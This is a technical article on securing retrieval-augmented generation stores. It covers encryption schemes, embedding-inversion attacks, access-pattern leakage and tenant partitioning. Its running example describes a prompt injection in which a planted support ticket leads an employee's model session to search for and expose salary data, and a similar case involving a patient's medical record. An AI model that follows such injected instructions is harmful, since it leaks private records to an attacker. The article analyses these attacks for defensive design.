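Zhou and colleagues begin with a threat model in which the attacker sends queries and tries to extract private text from the answers. Their proof instead covers an adversary who sees only what is in persistent storage, while secure hardware protects the keys and all intermediate results. They prove a standard property called IND-CPA security against this adversary. Informally, if he chooses two messages and receives the encryption of one of them, he cannot identify which it was meaningfully more often than by guessing.

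They also prove that a stolen chunk key does not reveal earlier keys in the chain. But each chunk contains the key to the next, so a thief can read all the later chunks, and one who obtains the first key can read everything. Their integrity proof shows that an attacker cannot feasibly forge a key that passes the server's check. However, that check compares a hash of the key and would not by itself detect changes to a chunk's encrypted text.

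None of these results covers an authorised session in which the model receives hostile instructions. In an example from the paper's appendix, a stranger asks for information about a patient, Mr Brown, and the system finds nothing in the public collection. When Mr Brown logs in and makes the same request, the system returns his symptoms and his doctor's advice to have a biopsy and an endoscopy. If his question also retrieves a public document containing an injected instruction, his login is still valid, the server still decrypts his collection, and the model can receive his medical record and the instruction in one prompt. The IND-CPA game involves ciphertexts and guesses but no prompt or model, so the proof cannot rule this out.

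SAG attaches a keyed checksum to each public document, which lets the server detect later tampering. The checksum would not reveal that a document was already malicious when the administrator accepted it.

The experiments also do not test a hostile instruction in the owner's own session. Zhou and colleagues report zero leakage on four datasets for ten attacks, seven of which were prompt attacks. For each dataset, they put 90 records in the public collection and stored 10 private ones separately. They attribute the failure of the prompt attacks to this separation, so storing the private records separately without encryption would presumably have stopped them too. Two other attacks tried to reconstruct text from the stored embeddings and failed because the embeddings were encrypted, which does support the claim about encryption.

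SAG's key arrangement still limits what an injected instruction can reach in such a session, although the proof doesn't cover this case. The server can decrypt one user's private collection after she logs in, so the instruction can reach only her records and the public ones. This holds as long as the server discards her keys afterwards or keeps them tied to her session.

*SD-RAG* (2026) starts from nearly the opposite assumptions. Its threat model treats every prompt as potentially hostile and the database as trusted, and a second model redacts the retrieved text before it reaches the answering model. A designer who worries about both a stolen disk and an injected prompt would need defences from both approaches. Few defences address an attacker who gathers information over many queries. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, only 2 of 56 defence papers do, and SAG is not one of them.

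The measured cost of SAG looks high at first. Zhou and colleagues timed collections of one to ten chunks, at 512 characters per chunk, and repeated each test 50 times. These are the averages:

| Chunks | Isolated: encryption | Isolated: decryption | Isolated: total | Chained: encryption | Chained: decryption | Chained: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 s | 0.8 ms | 1.59 s | 1.22 s | 1.3 ms | 1.60 s |
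| 5 | 1.66 s | 1.8 ms | 2.07 s | 3.06 s | 2.9 ms | 3.49 s |
| 10 | 1.83 s | 2.9 ms | 2.27 s | 5.96 s | 5.7 ms | 6.41 s |

The totals also include about 0.4 seconds for organising the chunks. Most of the time goes to encryption, which happens once, at upload. AES should need far less than a second for a few kilobytes, and the published encryption procedure includes the embedding step, so most of the encryption time is probably spent on calls to the embedding model.

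The server must decrypt the chunks again for each search, which takes longer as the collection grows. Between one and ten chunks, each additional chunk adds about 0.23 milliseconds in the isolated version and 0.49 in the chained one. At those rates, decrypting a department's 4,900 chunks would take about 1.1 seconds in the isolated version and 2.4 in the chained one before ranking could start, though this is a long extrapolation from ten chunks. The isolated version also has an advantage at that size because the server can decrypt chunks in parallel, whereas in the chained version it must decrypt each chunk to get the key for the next.

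Documents shared within a department also pose a difficulty, because SAG assigns private data to individual users. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that strict per-user encryption can conflict with searching a shared index.

### Stolen backups, revocation and deletion

All four key arrangements protect backups sent to other buildings and companies, and old disks removed from the data centre, as long as the key does not go with them.

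Control of the master key also lets a customer revoke access. A customer who leaves a provider or discovers an intruder on the database server can disable the key, and the key service will no longer unwrap the data keys. The database loses access once it drops the unwrapped keys from its memory, which may take minutes or hours depending on its settings. Revocation cannot protect text that an attacker has already read. It is also a drastic response to a hijacked session, because if one key covers the whole store, disabling it shuts out every user.

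Separate keys make both revocation and deletion more precise. A company that must erase a former client's documents may have copies on dozens of backup tapes that it cannot edit. If those documents have their own key, the company can make every copy unreadable by destroying the key and all its backups. In the running example, destroying the sales key would erase 4,900 chunks, whereas with a single key the company could erase either all 50,000 or none.

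Both benefits depend on having no plain copies elsewhere, and a RAG system tends to make several. The ingestion job decrypts a document to cut it into chunks. If it then writes the chunks to an index under the store's general key, the original file's protection no longer applies to them. This can undo even Double Key Encryption. Microsoft offers a software kit that lets other applications with sufficient permissions process double-key files, and a company could use it to build an ingestion job that copies those files into an ordinary vector database.

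Decrypted text is also copied after the system answers. Copilot stores prompts and responses in the user's mailbox, where the company can search and export them for a legal case. Other applications log prompts for debugging or cache recent answers. A chunk copied to any of these places remains readable there after someone destroys the key to the original. If users share a cache, one user can also receive text decrypted for another without any call to the key service.

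A company may encrypt the text of its chunks but leave their embeddings readable, because an ordinary vector database cannot rank encrypted ones. An attacker who obtains the embeddings can try to reconstruct the text from them, a technique called embedding inversion.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data in memory from the server operator. It uses a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program running inside, a procedure called attestation. A key service can require this statement and release the data key only to a program the customer has approved.

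SAG's proof assumes secure hardware of this type, and Zhou and colleagues give Intel's SGX as an example. The assumption matters a great deal because the server handles a user's keys and decrypted collection at every search. It is also open to doubt, since the paper cites a survey of published attacks on SGX.

To prevent the operator from reading plain text anywhere in a RAG system, a company would have to protect every machine that handles it, including those that run the embedding model and the language model. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measures the cost of doing this on protected processors and graphics chips. It considers attacks by administrators and other tenants, and its tests include RAG. It finds that Intel processors with special instructions for matrix arithmetic can be more cost-efficient than Nvidia's H100 chips in confidential mode. The hardware may therefore be affordable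 for some systems, though the best choice will depend on model size and the number of users.

Attestation verifies which program is running, but not whose instructions the language model is following. The approved program includes a model that reads retrieved text and a function that runs the model's searches. When the model follows the instruction in the planted ticket to look up salary bands, the function runs that search inside protected memory, as its developers intended it to do with any search from the model.

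A system can also hide a search from the server that performs it. In *GoldenRetriever* (2026), the retrieval server works entirely on encrypted data, so its operator cannot see the query or which documents matched. The server that runs the language model generates the keys and is the only party with the secret key, so the model receives readable documents whether or not it has been hijacked.

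## Searching over encrypted embeddings

If only the chunks are encrypted, an attacker who copies the readable embeddings may be able to rebuild much of the text from them. Encrypted vector search therefore protects the embeddings too. The client (whichever machine holds the keys) encrypts the embeddings before upload and decrypts the search results.

The schemes belong to three main families. Distance-preserving encryption distorts each embedding with a secret key but roughly keeps the order of distances, so an ordinary server can rank the distorted versions. Homomorphic encryption lets the server do arithmetic on ciphertext and return an encrypted answer. Access-hiding schemes also conceal which records the client fetches, information the other two usually reveal.

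### Rebuilding text from its embedding

Morris and colleagues published the best-known inversion attack, Vec2Text, in 2023. One trained model turns a stolen embedding into a first guess at the text. The attacker embeds this guess with the victim's embedding model, and a second trained model compares the two embeddings and rewrites the guess. He repeats the correction until the guess stops getting closer. In its strongest setting, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, according to Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*

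Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2Text against two newer commercial embedding models and an older open one. They tested it on five kinds of text, with 800 examples of each, all 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed up to five corrections. The table shows how often the attack recovered the exact text, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General instructions |
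|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (open) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health-related prompts came from a general collection of instructions, not medical records, and their repetitive phrasing may have made them easier to recover. Inexact reconstructions of ordinary prose were often close in meaning to the original. Reconstructed prose averaged above 87 out of 100 for all three models on BERTScore, which measures similarity to the original. But Elaasar and Lopes did not count how often names or numbers were recovered correctly, and those details would matter most in a salary list.

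Exact recovery is probably rarer for whole chunks, which are usually several times longer than these test sentences. But training the attack against OpenAI's model took only about 62 hours on five workstation graphics cards.

Newer attacks need less preparation, and *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two. ALGEN, from 2025, needs a small number of leaked embeddings and query access to the victim's embedding model. The attacker trains a text generator on public data, then learns a linear map from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's own. Zero2Text, from 2026, needs no leaked examples or prior training. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reviews another attack that works without direct queries to the victim's model, so keeping the model's name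 private is unlikely to be enough.

Simple distortions of the embeddings also give limited protection. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* that multiplying every embedding by a secret number gives no protection, because an attacker can rescale them all to length one. Random noise hinders inversion, but enough noise to stop it also harms retrieval.

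Feng and colleagues propose having a language model write several questions that each document could answer, then storing the embeddings of those questions instead of the document's own. An attacker who inverts an embedding then recovers a question instead of the document. When the attacker knew the method, the recovered text had an average ROUGE-1 score of 0.3376, where 1 would mean that it contained the same words as the document. The questions still indicate what each document is about.

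### Encryption that keeps distances comparable

*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* combines distorted embeddings with ordinary AES encryption of the files in a system called ppRAG. It encrypts the embeddings with a scheme called CAPRISE. A search works as follows:

1. The client picks a secret scale factor s and a secret key K.
2. For each stored embedding, the client draws a random value r. From K and r, it generates noise λ with a random direction and a length below 3sβ/8, where β is a setting that controls the amount of noise.
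3. The client uploads the distorted embedding e′ = se + λ, the value r and the AES-encrypted file. Someone with K and s can regenerate the noise from r and undo the distortion, but the server cannot.
4. To search, the client first adds separate noise to the question's embedding, so that repeated questions do not look identical. It then encrypts the result as in steps 2 and 3, with the noise limited to sβ/8.
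5. The server ranks the stored embeddings by distance and returns the nearest k′. This number is larger than k because the noise from step 4 may have pushed some of the true best matches down the list.
6. The client decrypts the embeddings, ranks them again and keeps the best k. It adds the text of those files to the prompt.

The limits on the noise explain why the ranking survives. Let D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> be the distances from the question to two stored embeddings before encryption, and D′<sub>1</sub> and D′<sub>2</sub> the distances afterwards. The question's noise and a stored embedding's noise together can change a distance by less than sβ/2, so

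$$D'_1 < sD_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}s\beta, \qquad D'_2 > sD_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}s\beta$$

If the first embedding is closer by more than β, it stays closer after encryption. Embeddings at more similar distances may swap places. (Here, the question's embedding is the one that leaves step 4's first stage, with the privacy noise already added.)

CAPRISE adds more noise to stored embeddings than to questions so that it is harder for the server to compare stored embeddings and learn which documents are related. The server can still detect the broad structure of the collection. The noise can change the distance between two stored embeddings by up to 3sβ/4, so two distances are guaranteed to keep their order if they originally differed by more than 1.5β. At the paper's setting of β = 0.2, this threshold is 0.3, while distances between embeddings of length one range from 0 to 2.

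In practice, distances often keep their order even when they differ by much less. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested Quiver, a vector database that supports an older distance-preserving scheme of the type that CAPRISE modifies. At β = 1.6, that scheme guarantees almost nothing about embeddings of length one, yet Quiver still returned 68.8% to 76.9% of the true 100 nearest records. Random noise in hundreds of dimensions tends to lengthen all distances by similar amounts, which leaves much of their order intact. The preserved order helps legitimate searches, but it also helps a server that compares stored embeddings.

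The ppRAG experiments include no figure for retrieval recall, the share of the true nearest chunks that a search returns. Quiver's recall was about 93% to 94% at β = 0.4, where its noise is slightly larger than CAPRISE's at β = 0.2. ppRAG's recall before the extra privacy noise may therefore be roughly similar, though the embeddings and the number of results differ.

Against Vec2Text, CAPRISE lowered the BLEU score, which measures matching word sequences, from 83.0 to 12.4. The ROUGE score fell less, from 0.950 to 0.492, so the reconstructions still shared many words with the originals. The experiment tested only the standard attack. An attacker could remove the scale factor, as Feng and colleagues suggest, leaving noise of at most 7.5% of an embedding's length. They could then train Vec2Text on embeddings with similar noise, which might recover more of the text.

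Encryption takes little time. Computing 128 embeddings took about 80 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, and encrypting them added 15. Hiding the question adds more overhead because the client has to download extra results. With 100,000 embeddings of 768 numbers each, the client had to download 58 results to find the best 5 at the weaker privacy setting and 258 at the stronger one. With 1,536 numbers per embedding, it had to download 145 and 982, respectively. The paper doesn't report how long a complete search takes.

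### Arithmetic on ciphertext

With homomorphic encryption, the server can add and multiply numbers without decrypting them. For two numbers x and y,

$$\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(x) \otimes \mathrm{Enc}(y)\big) \approx xy$$

where ⊗ is the server's operation on the two ciphertexts. A common similarity score multiplies two embeddings number by number and adds the products, so the server can compute it this way. Ranking is harder because it requires comparisons, which are neither additions nor multiplications.

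For a long time, homomorphic search was too slow to use. *Transform Before You Query* (He, Fei and colleagues, 2025) cites a scheme that needed nearly two days for one query over 4,096 items. The paper's own system avoids encryption. The user embeds her question with a local model and translates the result into an approximation of the embedding the server's model would have produced. This protects her question but not the stored documents.

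*PRAG* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) encrypts both documents and questions with the homomorphic scheme CKKS and offers two ways to handle comparisons. In PRAG-I, the server approximates each comparison with a polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications. In PRAG-II, the server sends encrypted distances to the client, which decrypts them, picks the closest candidates and tells the server where to search next.

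Both versions divide the documents into clusters and link nearby embeddings in a graph within each cluster. In PRAG-I, the client keeps unencrypted copies of the cluster centres, so it can choose the relevant clusters itself. A local language model then writes several variants of the question for each cluster, and the client sends their encrypted embeddings to the server. The server starts at one point in each graph and keeps moving to neighbours closer to the query until it finds none. The client merges the resulting lists and looks up the text of the best matches in a local database.

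CKKS adds a small error to each score, which can reverse the order of two documents with similar scores. Li and colleagues choose the encryption parameters so that the total error stays below half the score difference they want to preserve.

They tested the system on 100,000 samples from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, returning 10 results per search. The table compares both versions with ppRAG:

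| | ppRAG | PRAG-I | PRAG-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares distances | Server, using distorted embeddings | Server, by approximation | Client, after decryption |
| What the server learns | Approximate distances and the records returned | Clusters searched and graph points visited | The same, plus the client's choices |
| Recall | Not reported | 72.45% | 74.45% |
| Time per search | Not reported | 1.29 s | 7.91 s |
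| Data exchanged per search | Not reported | 4.1 MB | 78.5 MB |
| Time to build the index | Not reported | 398 s | 289 s |

PRAG is much faster than the earlier secure schemes in the same comparison, which took between 166 and 4,107 seconds per search, but it still misses more than a quarter of the true nearest documents. Most of these misses may come from the index rather than the encryption. Li and colleagues designed PRAG-II to match an ordinary graph search closely, and it finds only 2 percentage points more of the nearest documents than PRAG-I. They don't report an unencrypted search of the same data, which would show whether PRAG-II does match one.

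Although the server cannot read the embeddings, it can see which points each search visits. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who used 10,000 searches to reconstruct the links between similar documents in the index's graph. Without countermeasures, the attacker recovered 34.7% of the links. Adding three dummy searches for every ten real ones reduced this to 6.8%, but searches took 28% longer and recall fell by less than a percentage point. Re-encrypting and rebuilding the index every 1,000 searches, without dummy searches, reduced it to 5.1%. With both measures, the attacker recovered 1.1%.

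These measurements are a better guide than the accompanying theorem. It limits the attacker's advantage to

$$\frac{Q}{(1+\rho)\,|\mathcal{D}|}$$

plus a negligible term, where Q is the number of searches between rebuilds, ρ the ratio of dummy to real searches and |D| the number of documents. For 10,000 searches without dummies, the formula gives 10%, far below the 34.7% in the simulation. The theorem's "advantage" is not identical to the share of links recovered, but the proof also assumes that a random search crosses any particular link with a probability of at most 1/|D|. Searches that start from the same point will cross some links far more often than that.

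A company with 20,000 searches a day would rebuild the index 20 times a day. If each rebuild took as long as the first, PRAG-I would need about 2.2 hours of computation a day for rebuilding alone.

### Learning categories from returned identifiers

An access pattern is the set of record identifiers that the server receives for each search. Even if the identifiers are meaningless strings, the server can track which records keep appearing together as long as the identifiers stay the same. Zhang, He and their coauthors use these repeated groupings in SAGE, an attack in which the server only observes legitimate searches and has no keys, similarity scores or readable text.

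Their worked example has seven encrypted medical records and five searches, each returning three records: {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6}. For each record, the attacker lists the searches that returned it:

| Record | Searches that returned it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 4, 5 |
| 6 | 4, 5 |
| 7 | 4 |

He then gives each pair of records a weight, which is the number of searches that returned both, divided by the number that returned either. With Q<sub>j</sub> as the list for record j,

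$$W_{j\ell} = \frac{|Q_j \cap Q_\ell|}{|Q_j \cup Q_\ell|}$$

Three searches returned record 1 or record 2, and two of them returned both, so the two records have a weight of 2/3. Records 5 and 6 always appeared together, so they have a weight of 1. Records 4 and 5 shared one search out of four, so they have a weight of 1/4. The strongest connections form two groups, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}.

The attacker doesn't know what either group is about. If he learns from elsewhere that record 2 concerns cardiology and record 6 dermatology, he can apply those labels to the other records in their groups. He can also guess the subject of a search from the records it returned. The fifth search returned one record from the cardiology group and two from the dermatology group, so he would guess dermatology.

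One version of SAGE uses a small number of known labels in this way. Another uses only the estimated proportion of records in each category, and matches the sizes of the groups to those proportions. Zhang and colleagues tested both with 2,000 searches that returned 100 records each. The table gives the average share of records that each method labelled correctly:

| Dataset | Categories | Random guess | Proportions known | 1% of labels known | 1% known, Quiver's encrypted search |
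|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 25.0% | 66.9% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 10.0% | 36.1% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| MedMCQA (medical questions) | 21 | 4.7% | 7.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 100 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 27.8% | 27.1% |

The last column uses Quiver's distance-preserving encryption at β = 1.6. The noise removed about a quarter of legitimate users' correct results but barely affected the attack.

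The attack with known labels doesn't depend much on sophisticated mathematics. On AG News, giving each record the label of the known record it shared the highest weight with was right 79.8% of the time. The attack can also work with few observations. With only 100 searches, SAGE correctly labelled 80.0% of the news records that appeared in them.

The version given only the proportions is much less reliable. On the medical questions and the images, it did worse than assigning every record to the largest category. It often found meaningful groups but failed to match each group to its category.

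SAGE infers categories but does not recover text. In the running example, a database host who knew the department of 500 of the 50,000 chunks might learn which others concern payroll and when employees search for them, but would not learn anyone's salary. For some organisations, the categories themselves are sensitive. For instance, a hospital's host could learn the diagnostic category of a patient's record.

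Zhang and colleagues did not test ppRAG or PRAG, but both reveal record identifiers to the server. ppRAG's extra results may not help much, since SAGE worked with 100 results per search, within the range that ppRAG downloads. PRAG's dummy searches would add misleading connections. Its periodic rebuilding might do less, because the published procedure changes the encryption and the graph but doesn't mention new record identifiers.

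### Hiding which records the client fetches

Replacing each identifier with a fixed pseudonym does not stop SAGE, because the pseudonyms appear together just as the originals did. Changing the pseudonyms regularly could help. In an idealised test, Zhang and colleagues divided the searches into periods of 50 to 500 and prevented the attacker from linking records between periods. The version of SAGE that uses only proportions then did worse than always guessing the largest category on both AG News and Yahoo Answers. The version that uses known labels also became much less accurate if the attacker could recognise the labelled records only in the first period, but it kept much of its accuracy if he could recognise them in every period.

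Private information retrieval offers a stronger solution. In a simple version, the client sends one encrypted number for every record, a 1 for the record it wants and a 0 for all the others. The server multiplies each record x<sub>i</sub> by its encrypted number and adds the results:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Enc}(b_i)\,x_i = \mathrm{Enc}(x_j)$$

Here b<sub>i</sub> is 1 only for the wanted record j, so the sum is an encryption of that record. The server does the same work on every record and cannot tell which one the client received. However, it must process all 50,000 chunks in the example store to return one.

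More efficient designs exist, but hiding which documents are fetched doesn't necessarily hide their contents. Li and colleagues list Pacmann, a private search system, among those that protect the question but leave the documents readable to the server. According to Zhang and colleagues, schemes that hide access generally require more computation, communication or deployment effort. SAGE doesn't work on such schemes because it relies on visible identifiers that can be linked.

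### A hijacked session still gets readable results

Suppose the company in the running example adopts one of these schemes, and the planted support ticket again makes the sales employee's session search for salary bands. The client encrypts the query with a valid key, the server finds the nearest chunks without being able to read them, and the client decrypts the results for the prompt, as it would for a legitimate question.

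If the application holds the keys to the whole store and nothing else restricts the search, an attacker can still reach all 50,000 chunks, and 200 searches can still return up to 1,000 of them. PRAG would slow the attacker somewhat but leave every chunk reachable. The 200 searches would take about 4 minutes in PRAG-I and 26 in PRAG-II, and PRAG's lower recall might make the attacker rephrase a search for one particular document.

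ppRAG could even increase the exposure if a developer implements it carelessly. At the stronger privacy setting in the 768-number test, the client receives 258 results in order to find the best 5. If it passes all of them to the model, the ceiling for 200 searches rises from 1,000 chunks to 51,600, more than the example store contains. Ordinary code therefore has to discard the extra results before building the prompt.

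Separate keys for each user or department could reduce the number of documents an attacker can reach, as they can with encrypted files, provided the application cannot use all the keys itself. But Li and colleagues designed PRAG for a single client's key and leave multiple keys to future work, and ppRAG also creates one set of keys for the collection. A company could build a separate encrypted index for each department, though it would then have to manage and search several indexes.

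Encrypted search can still be worthwhile for an organisation that doesn't trust its database host or fears that someone will break into the host's servers, such as a hospital that stores patient notes with a cloud provider. Encryption at rest doesn't stop the server operator from reading embeddings and feeding them directly into Vec2Text. With encrypted search, he would see only distorted or encrypted embeddings. Categories and access patterns would still leak, and if the hospital couldn't accept that, it would need a scheme that also hides access.

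A hospital that wants to keep its notes private would also have to keep readable text away from other outside companies. PRAG's prototype sends the text of every document and question to OpenAI's embedding service, so the hospital would have to run an embedding model itself. It would also have to run the language model that receives the retrieved chunks.

A company that runs the database and the application on its own machines, under the same administrators, gains much less from searching over encrypted embeddings. An intruder who controls the application could use its keys to search and decrypt the store, however well the database protects the embeddings.

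## Splitting the store by tenant, role or document permission

Unlike most encryption, splitting the store can reduce what a hijacked session reads, because the database searches only the session's own part. In the running example, splitting by department would limit the sales employee's session to her 5,900 chunks, as long as the split is enforced. The ways to split a store differ in how much has to fail before one tenant's chunks reach another.

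### From separate databases to filters in application code

The table lists five arrangements, starting with the strongest separation. A collection is a set of embeddings that the database searches as one unit (some products call it an index or a table). A namespace is a partition inside a collection, and each query searches only the namespace it specifies. A row-level rule is a permission check that the database applies to every record. A metadata filter selects records by labels such as a customer number, and application code has to add the filter to each query.

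| Arrangement | What must go wrong before another tenant's chunks appear | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate database | The application connects to the wrong database, with a login that works there | A database to patch, back up and monitor for each tenant |
| Separate collection | The application names the wrong collection, and its login can read it | Overhead for each collection, and often a limit on their number |
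| Namespace | The application names the wrong namespace | Copies or extra searches for shared documents |
| Row-level rule | The rule is wrong, the login is exempt from it, or the database receives the wrong user's identity | Slower searches for users who can read little |
| Metadata filter | One query lacks the filter, or one chunk has a wrong or missing label | As above, plus a check of every piece of code that searches |

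Giving each tenant a separate database on its own server also limits the damage from faults in the database software, because an intruder who breaks into one tenant's server finds no other tenant's data there. The other four arrangements all depend on one shared system working correctly.

When the store is split into separate collections, the database can check the login's permissions as well as the collection's name. In ScyllaDB's cloud database, according to its documentation, a login needs permission to read a table before it can run a similarity search on it, and the database checks this before the query reaches the machines that hold the vector indexes. A sales department login without permission to read the payroll table would get an error if it tried to search that table. But a service credential that can read every table passes every check, so the application needs to use a different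 login for each tenant.

A database may also limit the number of collections. In *What is the best way to handle thousands of clients*, a thread on Pinecone's user forum, the user team2 described reaching the limit of 100 indexes per project with 10,000 clients to serve, each needing up to three indexes. The reply recommended one namespace per client.

Pinecone's *Implement multitenancy* recommends that companies with many customers give each customer a separate namespace. Every read and write targets one namespace. Pinecone stores each namespace separately and calls this physical isolation. A company can remove a departing customer's data by deleting that customer's namespace. An index can have from 100 namespaces on the cheapest plan to 1,000,000 on the most expensive.

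*Multi tenancy*, the documentation for a vector database toolkit, instead describes namespaces as logical isolation and uses "physical" only for other kinds of partition. The distinction matters little against prompt injection, because the namespace is an argument of the query. If an attacker can change that argument, the database will search another tenant's namespace however it stores the data. Pinecone claims only that namespaces reduce the risk that an application bug will cause a search of the wrong tenant's data.

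Searching a namespace can also be much cheaper than searching a shared collection with a metadata filter. Pinecone bills each search at one read unit per gigabyte in the namespace. If 100 tenants have 1 GB each, searching one tenant's namespace uses one unit, while a filtered search of a single 100 GB namespace uses 100, because Pinecone scans all the data regardless of the filter. The difference hardly matters in a store of 50,000 chunks, where the embeddings take up about 0.3 GB at 1,536 numbers per embedding and four bytes per number.

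Row-level rules suit permissions that cut across tenants. PostgreSQL can look up the user's roles and the documents each role may read, then return only the permitted rows. The rules apply even if a developer forgets about them. However, PostgreSQL exempts administrators and, by default, the table's owner, so an application that logs in as the owner can read every row. The rules also don't restrict individual users if they all reach the database through one service account. hoop.dev's *A guide to RBAC in vector databases*, published by a vendor of access controls, describes teams that define roles in a company directory but grant them all to one such account.

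A metadata filter can fail without an error message. In the example code of *Per-User Isolation*, from the agent framework Agno, each embedding carries its owner's ID. A search with a user's ID returns that user's chunks and the shared ones. A search with an empty ID returns everything, which is meant as a view for administrators, and a document uploaded without an ID is visible to everyone. A bug that loses the user's ID on the way to the database would therefore give that user's session an administrator's view. The same bug during an upload would make the user's document visible to everyone. Code that rejected empty IDs in both searches and uploads would return an error instead of leaking data.

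### Filtering after the search or during it

A permission filter can exclude forbidden chunks while the database searches for the best matches, or remove them from the results afterwards. Either way, the chunks never reach the model, provided the filter runs before the application builds the prompt. The choice mainly affects how many useful results are left.

Suppose the database finds the 5 nearest chunks in the whole store and then removes those that the sales employee may not read. If relevance were unrelated to permission, each result would have an 11.8% chance of being readable. The average number left would be

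$$5 \times \frac{5{,}900}{50{,}000} = 0.59$$

and 53% of searches would return nothing at all. To expect 5 readable results, the database would have to examine k/s candidates, where s is the share of the store that the user may read:

$$\frac{k}{s} = \frac{5}{0.118} \approx 42.4$$

That means 43 candidates, but 43 would contain at least 5 readable chunks in only about 58% of searches. The database would need to return about 75 candidates to reach 95%.

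Real questions differ from this baseline because the most relevant chunks are usually ones the user may read. A sales employee mostly asks about sales, so the filter removes few of the nearest chunks. When an injected prompt makes the system search for salary bands on her behalf, the filter removes most of them. If all 4,900 chunks of the personnel department ranked above everything she may read, the database would have to examine 4,905 candidates to find 5 readable ones. The attacker would get nothing useful from those 5, but a legitimate user whose question resembles another department's documents could miss an answer she is entitled to.

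*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) measured this effect by varying the share of queries that came from the user's own readable data. When queries came from outside that data, a single index with a filter after the search found only about 90% to 93% of the 10 nearest readable records. An index that held only the user's readable data found at least 99% whatever the share.

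Examining more candidates takes time. Many vector databases use HNSW, a graph of linked embeddings that they search from neighbour to neighbour, much as PRAG does, while keeping a list of the best candidates so far. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2026), in *HONEYBEE*, model the recall of a search with a filter afterwards. While the list is short, recall grows in proportion to its length, called ef:

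$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{\mathit{ef} \times s}{k}$$

It levels off with longer lists. In one test, users could read 3.6% of the data on average, and finding the top 100 results took a list of more than 3,000 candidates. The length predicted by k/s is 100/0.036, or about 2,778.

Filtering during the search keeps forbidden chunks off the list from the start. But if the search ignores forbidden points in the graph completely, it may find no path to some readable ones. The ACORN index gives each point more neighbours so that the readable points stay linked after filtering. In the test by Han and colleagues, one version of ACORN found 94% to 97% of the right records, but a lighter version found fewer than 40%.

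For a user who can read only a few chunks, the database can skip the graph and compare the query with every embedding the user can read. On a fast desktop processor, this was faster than HNSW for groups of up to roughly 3,000 embeddings. The sales employee can read 5,900 chunks, about twice that many, so either method should be fast enough for her.

Some applications receive unfiltered results and remove the forbidden chunks themselves. The model never receives those chunks, but they have left the database and may end up in the application's logs or cache. Pinecone suggests this approach as one alternative to filters that list many individual users, partly because its database rejects a filter condition with more than 10,000 values. Pinecone also suggests filtering by group, such as a project or role, which keeps the list short and the forbidden chunks in the database.

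### Documents that several roles share

Namespaces work well for separating a software company's customers, because one customer rarely needs to read another's documents. Each chunk belongs in one namespace, and each user searches only one. Within a company, many documents have several groups of readers, so the company must copy those documents into several namespaces or divide the store into smaller pieces.

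In the running example, copying the company-wide chunks into every department's namespace makes the store only 18% larger. Each of the ten departments gets a namespace with its own 4,900 chunks and a copy of the 1,000 company-wide ones, for a total of 59,000 chunks instead of 50,000. Alternatively, the company can put the company-wide chunks in an eleventh namespace and search two namespaces for each question. The application must then pass only the best 5 of the 10 results to the model. If it passes all 10, the most an attacker can read in 200 searches doubles to 2,000 chunks.

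Suppose instead that two other departments can also read each department's chunks. Each namespace would then need 15,700 chunks, and the ten together would hold 157,000, or 3.14 times the original number. The extra sharing would make filtering more efficient, however, because each user could read 31.4% of the store and retrieving 16 candidates would yield about 5 readable ones on average.

The company could avoid copies altogether by creating one namespace for each exact combination of departments that may read a chunk. Ten departments have 1,023 possible combinations, and each department belongs to 512 of them. Companies use only some of these, but the number can still be large. The three sets of permissions that Han and colleagues tested had 64 to 87 roles and 641 to 757 combinations in use. Searching dozens of small namespaces repeats the fixed overhead of a search in each one.

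Copies also make it harder to withdraw access. If the sales department loses the right to read a document, someone has to delete it from the sales namespace while leaving it in the others. Any hijacked session in sales can still read a copy that was missed. A single copy with a row-level rule needs only one permission change.

### HoneyBee

HoneyBee, the system that Zhong and colleagues built, makes some copies but not all of them. It treats each role as a unit and keeps all the documents that a role may read in one partition. The administrator sets a memory budget, and the software then works as follows:

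1. It starts with one partition that holds every document and every role.
2. It takes the largest partition that still has more than one role and tries moving each role to a new partition. A document that both a moved role and a remaining role may read has to be in both partitions.
3. It makes the move that its model predicts will speed up searches most for each unit of added memory.
4. It repeats this until further moves would not help or would exceed the budget.

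When a user sends a query, HoneyBee looks up which partitions cover their roles, searches those partitions, removes the chunks the user isn't allowed to read, and merges the results.

Zhong and colleagues tested this in PostgreSQL with artificial permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles. They compared it with three alternatives: a row-level rule on a single index, one partition per role, and one partition per combination of roles that a user holds. The table shows memory use relative to the single index when retrieving the 10 nearest results at 95% recall.

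| Pattern of permissions | Average share readable | Memory: one partition per role | Memory: one per combination | HoneyBee compared with the row-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, like an organisation chart | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× | 6 times as fast, with 1.4× memory |
| Random | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× | 1.3 times as fast, with 1.9× memory |
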